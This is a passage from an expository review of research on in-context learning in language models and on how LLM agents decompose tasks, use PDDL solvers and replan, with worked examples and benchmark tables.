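The proof is convincing within its scope, but it defines in-context learning as a fall in loss as context grows, which copying, recognition and learning can all produce. In the coin example, the model only has to recognise which of two familiar coins is being flipped. Riechers and colleagues restrict their claim to contexts that resemble the training data. Their derivation therefore explains why some adaptation appears without anyone designing it, but not how a model will handle a rule that was absent from its training data.

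### Mechanisms inside the network

Another approach is to look inside the model. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that weight earlier tokens and pass information from them to the current position. Catherine Olsson and colleagues identified a kind called the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head predicts B. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records at each position which token came before. The induction head finds a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If a story mentions Zelda Quist, this mechanism can supply "Quist" the next time "Zelda" appears, even if the name was not in the training data.

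A literal induction head could not help with "spinach", which appears only once in the invented prompt. Function-vector heads offer a more abstract mechanism. Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Inserting that representation into a model's processing of another prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. Rød and colleagues cite a comparison by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads when learning from a few examples. Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training.

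A function vector for opposites could simply retrieve a familiar task, so knowing which heads are active doesn't show whether a model is recognising a task or learning one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate heads for the two abilities. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the new input. Induction heads overlap with the recognition heads, so disabling induction heads also damages recognition. However, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small transformers and describes a "task recognition head" that can generalise to new tasks if the network is large enough and its training data are diverse enough.

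Some of this task information is reusable. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of each attention head with and without examples in the prompt. The examples change the output by an affine transformation, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant. For a given task, this transformation is nearly the same across inputs, and the researchers could store it and apply it later as a change to the network.

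#### Attention as gradient descent

A more ambitious proposal is that the network runs a learning algorithm as it reads the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule y = 2x, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for y when x is 3. Gradient descent could start with a slope of 0 and take one step to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the new slope is 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can make the same prediction without calculating a slope. It multiplies each example's x by the new x, uses the result to weight that example's y, then adds the weighted values and scales the sum by 0.1, which gives 0.1 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 3. A second step of gradient descent, which another layer could carry out, would give 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

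Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed attention weights that perform a step of gradient descent, and found that ordinary training on regression tasks could lead a transformer to the same weights. Damai Dai and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained GPT-style language models, arguing that in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

Pretrained language models do not necessarily run gradient descent just because a network could. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected in 2024 that the supporting studies relied on hand-built weights or on networks trained specifically for in-context regression. When they tested a real language model, in-context learning and gradient descent changed its outputs in different ways. Gilad Deutch and colleagues found in the same year that the usual similarity measures gave untrained networks scores comparable to those of trained ones, even though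 untrained networks cannot learn in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how the two methods behave on artificial languages. Fine-tuning, which uses gradient descent, worked better on new strings of the same kind as the examples, while the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. Their biases were similar at first but diverged as both learned the language better. These findings make a strict equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent unlikely in ordinary models, though a looser resemblance remains possible.

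Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general equivalence. In a transformer, the output of attention passes to a further set of weights, W. Let *a* be the attention output for a token without the context, and δ the change that the context makes to it. The network would then give the same result without the context if someone changed W by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

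In a small example, *a* is (1, 0), the context changes it to (1, 2), and W is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The formula alters W so that it also adds twice the first coordinate to the second, and the altered weights turn (1, 0) into (1, 2) without any context. Dherin and colleagues tested a version of the result for deeper networks on a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

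The theorem does not show that a prompt really trains the model. The computer never calculates the change in weights, and a different input would need a different change. The equation also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their description of successive updates as gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of updates can be written that way. Their stronger evidence comes from a transformer trained on regression, in which the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as those of actual fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way. The equivalence does undermine the argument that a model with frozen weights cannot be learning, because the prompt has the same effect on the output as a change in weights would.

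### How well models learn from examples

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) answers its title question with a qualified yes. The paper defines learning as generalisation, meaning that a learner that has seen examples must, with high probability, make few errors on new cases, including cases from a different distribution. This definition does not require any particular method, so in-context learning can satisfy it in principle. To find out how far it does in practice, de Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros or whether one string is the reverse of another. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

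Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful used in most demonstrations of in-context learning. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of the normal prompts as the number of examples grew. This suggests that the models were getting the task from the examples rather than recognizing it from the instructions. They learned some tasks better than others. At its best, average accuracy was 94% for finding a given pattern in a string and only 63% for checking a path through a maze, although a simple machine with no memory beyond its current state can do both. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples, and it fell more than three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its reasoning, as with examples alone.

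From this, de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one. That seems fair for the models in the study, although the standard is strict. The usual mathematical theory of learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and the conventional algorithms that de Wynter ran for comparison also did worse on all but one of their tasks when the distribution shifted. The study excludes reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to have some of the same weaknesses.

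Rød and colleagues found a different weakness in small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions. They put examples of a linear function in the prompt, switched to a quadratic one and asked for a prediction. The more linear examples came first, the worse the prediction was. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before. They also describe an earlier experiment in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered questions about a single short story perfectly but got only about 75% right when its context held eight stories. This could matter for agents, because their contexts often still contain records of abandoned plans.

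### When copying and the right answer conflict

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., September 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a model copies patterns from its prompt. The researchers gave models prompts whose examples share a pattern that the right answer breaks. In one prompt, the answers to a series of additions and subtractions happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence will answer 4 instead of 8. In other prompts, all the solved examples have the same answer, and the new question has a different one. The researchers scored a model by whether it gave a higher probability to the right answer or to the one that fits the pattern.

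The models already know how to subtract, so these prompts test whether they copy or recognize the task. Wen and colleagues used flipped labels, as Wei and colleagues had, to test whether models rely on knowledge from pretraining or learn the task. They ran the tests on versions of OLMo3, an open model with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, saved at many points during its pretraining.

The 7B model tended strongly to copy. Its accuracy at counting how often a letter occurred in a word stayed near 0% throughout pretraining when the four preceding examples all had the same answer. The 32B model gave the right answer more often, but not reliably. On the arithmetic sequence, it scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Flipped labels produced similar swings. On film reviews, small models kept to the original meaning of the labels,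 while large ones often followed the new rule.

These jumps do not seem to be ordinary noise. The models had stable scores on common benchmarks, and the jumps also appeared in the probabilities the models gave their answers. A single further training step hardly changed the behaviour, and averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the jumps without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple copying mechanisms and more general ones compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data influence which dominates. In a small follow-up, they continued training the 32B model on data chosen to favour either copying or generalisation, and its behaviour stabilised in the intended direction.

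Whether a language model copies or generalises can differ between two sizes of the same model, and even between two versions of one model saved a short time apart. It therefore makes little sense to ask the question of language models in general. Wen and colleagues tested models during pretraining, before the further training that turns them into assistants or agents, so we can't infer from their figures how often a current agent copies. The figures do show that success on standard benchmarks doesn't always reveal whether a model is copying or generalising.

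### "It only matches patterns, so it does not learn"

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model produces its answers by matching patterns.
2. A system that produces its answers by matching patterns does not learn.
3. Therefore, a language model does not learn from its context.

If "patterns" means surface regularities in the prompt, the first premise is false as a general claim. A model that followed only the sequence of labels could not have applied flipped labels to new reviews, as text-davinci-002 did. If "patterns" means any regularity that connects inputs to outputs, the premise is true, but it is also true of every statistical learning method.

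The second premise is false on this broader meaning, because pattern matching and learning do not exclude each other. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples, finds the one most similar to a new case and copies its label. It only matches patterns, yet it is a textbook learning algorithm, and de Wynter used it as a standard of comparison. Given some measure of similarity between foods, it would answer "yellow" for spinach. By Mitchell's definition, under which a system learns if its performance improves with experience, even an induction head learns something when it completes the name Zelda Quist, though what it learns is too narrow to meet de Wynter's requirement of generalisation. The argument works only if "pattern" has a broad meaning in the first premise and a narrow one in the second.

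Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude from empirical evidence that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. Treating memorisation and a symbolic algorithm as the only two options excludes the intermediate position that the evidence supports.

Everything a model does in context depends on its training data, but this doesn't by itself rule out learning, because no learner can generalise without prior assumptions. The biologist who expected insects of about 10 cm got those assumptions from earlier species and still learned from new measurements. Dependence on training also doesn't limit a network to repeating what it did there. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) cites an experiment in which a frozen network improved with experience on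 slot-machine problems whose best levers were the opposite of those in training. The paper also proves, for a simplified transformer that learns to predict rewards, that one of the best possible solutions to the training problem is a network that runs a reinforcement learning algorithm as it reads its context. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, but the paper's own experiments suggest that it can.

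The objection is stronger if training supplied the answer as well as the means of finding it. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) assumes that pretraining data are a mixture of many hidden tasks and proves that a model can then learn those tasks efficiently from its context. It concludes that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. It is quite possible that a model met every version of the food rule in pretraining, because there are only six ways to match three colours to three labels one to one. The model would then only have to identify the right version. With twenty categories and twenty labels, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. No model could have stored them all separately, so if it labelled new words correctly, it would have had to work out the mapping from the examples. The difference between recognition and learning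 is therefore partly one of degree, but tests can be designed to fall clearly on one side.

In-context learning can show that pretraining gave an agent a way of learning, but not that this way of learning is still improving. The same is true of a trained RL² network. Even showing that the agent can learn requires a task that the model cannot simply recognise. For example, a tester could change Minesweeper, without telling the agent, so that each number counts a cell's safe neighbours instead of its neighbouring mines. An agent that only recognised the game would misread the board and keep losing, whereas one that could learn from its losses would start to interpret the numbers differently.

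## How agents break a goal into sub-goals

Before its first click, the Minesweeper agent split its goal into three steps: open a region, work out where the mines are, and open the rest. Each step is a sub-goal, an intermediate state or subtask that should bring the agent closer to its goal. Decomposition means choosing the sub-goals and deciding how they fit together. The model could have recalled these three from its training data. In other agents, a person writes the steps into the scaffold, or a separate program works them out.

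### Kinds of decomposition

An agent can write a full plan before it acts. Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method that Qi and colleagues describe in their survey, has the model list the steps and then carry them out in order. With LLMCompiler, the model instead writes a graph of which steps depend on which, and software runs independent steps at the same time. A full plan is easy to check in advance, but it can only use information the agent has before it explores its environment.

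Agents can also choose sub-goals one at a time while acting. ReAct, a widely used prompting method, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, so each step can use the latest result. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, proposes a sub-goal, writes code to achieve it and keeps the code that works for later use. SelfGoal builds a tree of goals during the task, picks the branches that matter most in the current state and splits them further if they are too vague to act on.

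In recursive decomposition, an agent starts with the whole task and splits only the parts it fails at. In delegation, an agent hands sub-goals to other agents, each with its own prompt and context. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses delegation to write surveys of scientific literature, with one agent to search for papers, one to group them by topic, one to write and one to evaluate the result. The designers fixed these four roles, so the main division of the work is the same for every topic.

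A fixed plan depends only on the goal and the starting information, while a dynamic decomposition also depends on the observations, actions and results so far in the episode. An agent that decomposes dynamically can use different sub-goals in two houses where the mugs are in different places. This alone shows only that the agent adapts, which is the weakest of the four claims about learning, because the agent doesn't have to keep anything after the episode ends.

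A sub-goal can also sound right but be impossible in the agent's environment. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of prerequisites to try to prevent this in the survival game Crafter. Making a wooden sword requires both collecting wood and placing a table (an AND relation), and defeating a zombie requires either a wooden or a stone sword (an OR relation). A language model extracts the graph from part of the game's code and the paper that describes the game, so the agent starts with knowledge it would otherwise have to learn by playing.

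### ADaPT: splitting a task after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, give a language model two roles. As the executor, it acts in the environment, and as the planner, it only writes sub-goals. A short hand-written program, the controller, connects the two:

1. Give the task to the executor, which acts until it reports "task completed" or "task failed" or runs out of steps.
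2. If the executor reports success, stop.
3. If it fails at the maximum depth, report failure.
4. Otherwise, ask the planner for a short plan, typically of three to five steps, joined by AND or OR.
5. Run this whole procedure on each step, one level deeper. With AND, every step must succeed. With OR, stop at the first step that does.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the desk in an unfamiliar house, and the maximum depth is three. The executor tries the whole task, searches a few rooms and fails. The planner then writes "find a mug AND clean the mug AND put it on the desk". The executor also fails to find a mug, so the planner splits that step into "look on the countertop OR look in the cabinet". The countertop is empty, but the executor finds a mug in the cabinet. It then cleans the mug and puts it on the desk without further splitting.

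It can be better to split only the difficult step, as a made-up example shows. If the executor finds a mug only 50% of the time, but succeeds at cleaning and at placing it 90% of the time each, the plan works in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%, of cases. If it can search two places in turn, with an independent 50% chance in each, the search succeeds 75% of the time and the whole plan about 61%. Splitting a step that already works can do harm, because two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed only 81% of the time.

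Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, purchases in the simulated shop WebShop, and Minecraft recipes in TextCraft, a game they built themselves. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Full plan first | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Retry the whole task | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
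| Reflexion (retry with notes on the failure) | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The row for retries is the most important comparison because ADaPT also gets several chances. Retrying, Reflexion and ADaPT made a comparable number of model calls, yet retrying alone helped only a little in ALFWorld and not at all in the other two environments. ADaPT's advantage therefore seems to come from splitting tasks into sub-tasks. It also split harder tasks further. Its successful runs averaged 1.9 levels of splitting for recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for recipes with three.

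ADaPT carries nothing over from one task to the next. It also relies on the executor to judge its own success, which worked well in these games but may not work well where success is harder to detect.

These results are from 2023, and agents built since then often leave the splitting to the model. *DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such agents that do research on the web. DeepResearcher has no separate planning step, and any plan emerges in the model's reasoning as it works. Cognitive Kernel-Pro has a planner that keeps a to-do list and a list of completed items. In both, the model can revise its sub-goals without a program controlling when it splits them.

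### The model, the scaffold and the solver

Several parts of an agent can contribute to a good decomposition. In ADaPT, the model writes the sub-goals and joins them with AND or OR, the prompt contains instructions to keep the plan short and examples of basic skills, and the controller determines when to split a task and when to give up. The controller can greatly affect performance. With the same model and only basic skills in its prompt, the executor completed 3.3% of a set of household tasks alone and 41.7% within ADaPT.

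A newer paper, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), found much less benefit from scaffolds. It compared four models, six prompting strategies and three agent designs over 1,800 episodes, using 50 tasks written in ordinary language and checking every action against a hidden formal model. Success varied more between models than between strategies or designs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a plan raised success by up to 20 percentage points for three of the models, but no gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not include ADaPT or any other recursive method.

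The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a full plan in advance, while agents that acted step by step solved at most 40%. A step-by-step agent could have requested the task description, written the same full plan and carried it out, but the agents changed the environment far more often than they inspected it, and a single impossible action ended the episode. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so these percentages don't show what the strongest current agents can do.

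A further possibility is to hand the search for a plan to a solver, a conventional program that does not use a language model. Most solvers read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file lists the types of objects, the relations between them and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In a delivery domain, the action of driving a truck could look like this:

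```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The precondition is that the truck is in the first city and a road connects the two. The effect is that the truck moves to the second city. A solver starts from the initial state, finds actions whose preconditions hold, computes the states they lead to and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Good solvers use estimates of the remaining distance to choose which states to explore first.

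*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between language models and a solver. A model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, and the solver looks for a plan. Another program checks the PDDL and reports errors, and a coordinating model picks an agent to repair them, for up to four rounds. A model then translates the plan back into ordinary language. In the revised version of the paper, which covers newer models, GPT-5.4 writing the plans itself solved 33.3% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names, while the full system solved 100%. In a delivery domain, the score rose from 49.3% to 100%.

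The 100% depended on both the model and the solver, because the solver could search for the actions only if the model had described the problem correctly. The full system also had error reports and several rounds of repair, so the 67-point gain can't be credited to the solver alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% alone, which left little room for improvement, and 97.3% with the system. Adding a solver can also make results worse. On difficult versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and only 20% with the system.

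One of the repair agents is "dynamic" in another sense, because the coordinating model writes its prompt to suit the current problem. When La Malfa and colleagues removed this agent, success rates hardly changed, but the remaining agents needed more rounds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of scheduling and travel problems, the average rose from 3.2 rounds to the limit of 4.

### Training an agent to plan

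Developers can also train the model itself to plan better. Fan, Yao and colleagues did this with DeepPlanner, an agent that answers questions by searching the web. To answer a typical question, such as where somebody's father was born, the agent must identify the father and then find his birthplace. The prompt requires the agent to write a plan before its first search, and the agent may revise the plan later.

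The researchers first measured how uncertain the model was about each token it wrote. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here, p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. If only two tokens are possible, H is about 0.69 when they are equally likely and about 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. During ordinary reinforcement learning, H averaged 0.78 for planning and 0.32 for the other stages. The model's probabilities were thus fairly concentrated when it wrote a search query or an answer, but much more spread out when it planned.

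In the ordinary version of the training, the model makes eight attempts at each question. An attempt earns 0.5 for following the required format and another 0.5 for a correct answer, but nothing if the format is wrong. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

A is the advantage. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of the eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0.5. The advantage is then about 1.73 for the first two and −0.58 for the other six. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, whether it belongs to the plan or to a routine search.

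DeepPlanner adds a bonus for uncertain tokens:

A′ = A + min(0.1 × H, |A| / 2)

For a planning token with an entropy of 0.78, the bonus is 0.078. The advantage rises from 1.73 to about 1.81 in a good attempt and from −0.58 to −0.50 in a poor one. Training therefore reinforces uncertain choices more when they led to success and penalizes them less when they led to failure, which helps keep it from ruling out alternatives too early. The second term in the brackets limits the bonus to half the size of the advantage, so the bonus can never turn a negative advantage positive.

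In each group, the training also doubles the advantage of the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls, as long as it made at least two. This gives more weight to questions that require some planning, without rewarding unnecessary searches.

A 7-billion-parameter model given ordinary training with a written plan averaged 64.4% on seven sets of questions. Doubling the best attempts raised the average to 64.7%, the entropy bonus raised it to 66.5%, and using both raised it to 67.1%. An earlier agent without the written plan scored 63.4%, but its developers had trained it on more questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of writing a plan.

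The reward doesn't measure the quality of the plan. The bonus goes to any uncertain token, and it favours planning only because most of the uncertainty is there. The results are good evidence that training can improve how an agent plans, but they don't show learning to learn, because the researchers didn't test whether DeepPlanner improves faster with further experience.

### Does the agent recall a familiar plan?

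A good decomposition may be a template that appeared many times in the model's training data. The standard test uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand stacks blocks into a given arrangement. The hand can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time, and it can only move a block that has nothing on top. Textbooks have used the puzzle for decades, so the training data very probably includes many solutions.

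In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), it has the same rules as the original but different names for objects and relations. The actions have new names as well, and *AlgoPilot* (2026) gives "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" as examples of the substitutes. Other versions use random strings. With random names, the drive action above could become:

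```
(:action k3w
  :parameters (?a - zub ?b ?c - fep)
  :precondition (and (mol ?a ?b) (tiv ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (mol ?a ?c) (not (mol ?a ?b))))
```

A solver treats both versions identically because its search doesn't use the names. A model that plans from the rules alone should solve either version.

Early models did badly on this test. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but none when misleading words or random strings replaced the usual terms. It solved 27% when the actions had new names but the goal kept its usual wording. This fits the idea that the model recognized familiar words and applied a method it already knew. Results like these led many researchers to conclude that language models could not plan.

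Newer models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some of them with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. The table gives the number of problems solved:

| Model or solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
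|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a leading solver | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer problems when random names replaced the original ones, so most of its success cannot depend on the meaning of words. It could still depend on recognising a familiar domain from its structure. The model's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, for example by identifying a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. The number of solved problems fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why performance fell so little, although the comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty.

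GPT-5.4's score of 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld may not contradict this progress. The model solved only 21.3% of problems in Depots, a warehouse domain with ordinary names, so the disguised names were not its main difficulty. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6% across four PlanBench domains, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on the same four. A difference in settings, such as how long each model could reason, may explain this gap better than a lack of ability.

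Comparisons between Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld can also mislead because the problems themselves often differ. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) avoided this by gradually replacing the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all replaced. It never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions. Since only the names changed, they must have caused the drop, though its exact size is uncertain with 40 problems.

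A failure under renaming shows that a model depends on familiar names, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised its earlier solutions. Familiar names help a reader keep track of a problem, and people would probably make more mistakes with "mol" and "tiv" too. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens.

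A model that succeeds can plan without the usual words, but it may not have worked out a new way to divide the problem. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of first putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, which works under any names. A tester would have to change the rules to find out whether the model could devise a different decomposition. If the table had room for only three blocks, for example, the usual strategy would fail on most larger problems, and the model would need other sub-goals.

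## Changing a plan during a task

Replanning means changing the sub-goals or their order because of something that happens during an episode. Suppose an agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. It plans to take a mug from the cabinet, wash it and carry it to the desk. The cabinet is empty, and the agent opens the dishwasher next. There are at least three explanations for what it did, although it seems to have changed its plan.

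The agent may still be following its original plan, which could have included the branch "look in the cabinet; if it is empty, try the dishwasher". It may also be opening things at random until it finds a mug. Or it may have noticed that the dishwasher's "finished" light was on, inferred that the mugs were inside and already clean, and dropped the washing step. Only the last explanation involves the agent revising its plan because its beliefs about the environment changed.

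If a tester saves the plan before the agent acts, anyone can check whether it already contained the branch. The tester can also distinguish revision from random retrying by restarting the agent many times from the moment it opens the cabinet and changing only what it sees. An agent that revises its plan will open the dishwasher more often when the light is on, and will then skip the washing, while an agent that retries at random will open it equally often whether the light is on or off.

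*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gives examples of the first two cases. One agent's plan for finding a winter coat on clearance ends with an instruction to adjust the filters and repeat if nothing qualifies. In another task, an agent tries three times to select the same theme park from a menu, clicking on the menu between attempts, and fails each time.

For the third case, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, had agents look for a coin in a building of nine rooms without telling them how the rooms connect. "Aggressive" agents guess the connections and plan a full route to the coin. If a move fails because there is no door, they plan again from where they stand. "Conservative" agents plan only as far as they have seen. Both kinds found the coin about equally often, but the aggressive agents made more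 failed moves. They also needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Without the statistics, they made only slightly fewer calls.

### Deciding when to replan

In that experiment, the scaffold asks for a new plan whenever an action fails. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, let the model decide for itself. At each step *t*, it either writes a new plan or keeps the old one:

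pₜ = a new plan if dₜ = 1, and pₜ₋₁ if dₜ = 0

Replanning is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the cost:

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > cost

V is the reward the agent can expect from this point on under a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans it might write. If the old plan is worth 5 points and a new one would be worth 6 on average, replanning is worthwhile as long as its penalty is less than 1 point. The penalty includes the extra text and time, and the instability from changing plans too often.

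Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B plan at fixed intervals in the survival game Crafter and in a maze-like search task. The model did best at intermediate intervals and worse when it planned at every step. In the search task, planning at every step also led to the most backtracking. Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not help, because it tended to plan either always or never.

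They therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then went through reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each planning token. Another language model judged that the agent dropped 35% of its plans for good reason after imitation alone and 41% after reinforcement learning, while the share it completed rose from 16% to 20%. These modest gains suggest that training can improve replanning.

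### Web agents that replan

Aghzal and colleagues divided a web agent's work into three levels. In high-level planning, the model splits the task into sub-goals. In low-level execution, it tries to achieve each sub-goal by clicking, typing and opening pages. The third level is replanning, which begins if a sub-goal fails after several attempts. If the agent judges the old plan salvageable, it continues from the last successful step. Otherwise, it starts again with a new plan. The study allowed one round of replanning.

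The researchers used 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the intermediate states that each task required, and the researchers turned these into short human plans. The agent mainly ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, which also judged whether each sub-goal and task had succeeded. In samples of 50, the researchers agreed with 82% of its verdicts on sub-goals and 86% on whole tasks.

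The model wrote its plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, the planning language described in the previous section. For the PDDL plans, the model itself wrote steps such as `(filter_by_price "low")` and then described their preconditions and effects, without using a solver to search for a plan. The PDDL plans averaged 4.4 sub-goals, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary-language plans and 3.0 for the human plans. They also resembled the human plans more closely than the ordinary-language plans did, and the agent carried them out almost as well as it did the human ones.

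But even with a human plan, the agent completed every sub-goal in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks, so planning was not its main weakness. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the addresses it opened directly did not exist.

The table compares the agent's plans with the human ones before and after replanning, in per cent. The first four rows divide up the steps in the human plans, and the last row gives the share of the agent's steps that matched none of them.

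| | Ordinary language, before | After | PDDL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Partial match | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Split into several steps | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The revised plans were thus less like the human ones, yet sub-goal completion and task success both rose. A plan can be less like the human one and still work better on a particular website. Suppose the human plan for the winter coat includes "filter by clearance", but the agent finds that it cannot operate that filter. It might still complete the task by searching for "clearance winter coats" and checking the size of each result.

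Two features of the measurements may also contribute. Sub-goal completion is measured against the agent's own sub-goals, so it can rise because the agent writes easier ones. That cannot explain the higher task success, which the judge assessed against the original request. Also, if the agent decides that its old plan is salvageable, it is prompted to list only the remaining steps. Comparing that list with the full human plan would count the completed steps as missing, which might explain the jump from 2.2% to 14.5% for PDDL.

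Aghzal and colleagues conclude that planning after exploring a website produces more workable plans. This is plausible, but replanning also gives the agent another try, and the study doesn't compare it with a second try made without information from the first. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) show that retrying one planning method can solve more tasks than using three different ones. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the household tasks of ALFWorld. For 89.8% of the tasks, at least one of the three methods succeeded, whereas three retries of the best method solved 96.3%.

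### Does the written plan govern the actions?

A revised plan is useful only if the agent's actions depend on it. Oota and colleagues had models write a plan, placed it in the context of a ReAct agent, and checked whether the agent carried out the steps in order. On three of their four benchmarks, the agent did so in only 12% to 45% of runs depending on the model and the tasks, and it did worse with longer plans. These figures are rough because the program that checked the steps agreed only modestly with human judges, and the judges agreed no better with each other.

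Having a plan in the context also made little difference to success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44% of tasks without a plan and 48% with one. It solved 84% when software enforced the plan by giving the model one sub-goal at a time. A judge's rating of a plan hardly predicted whether the agent would succeed.

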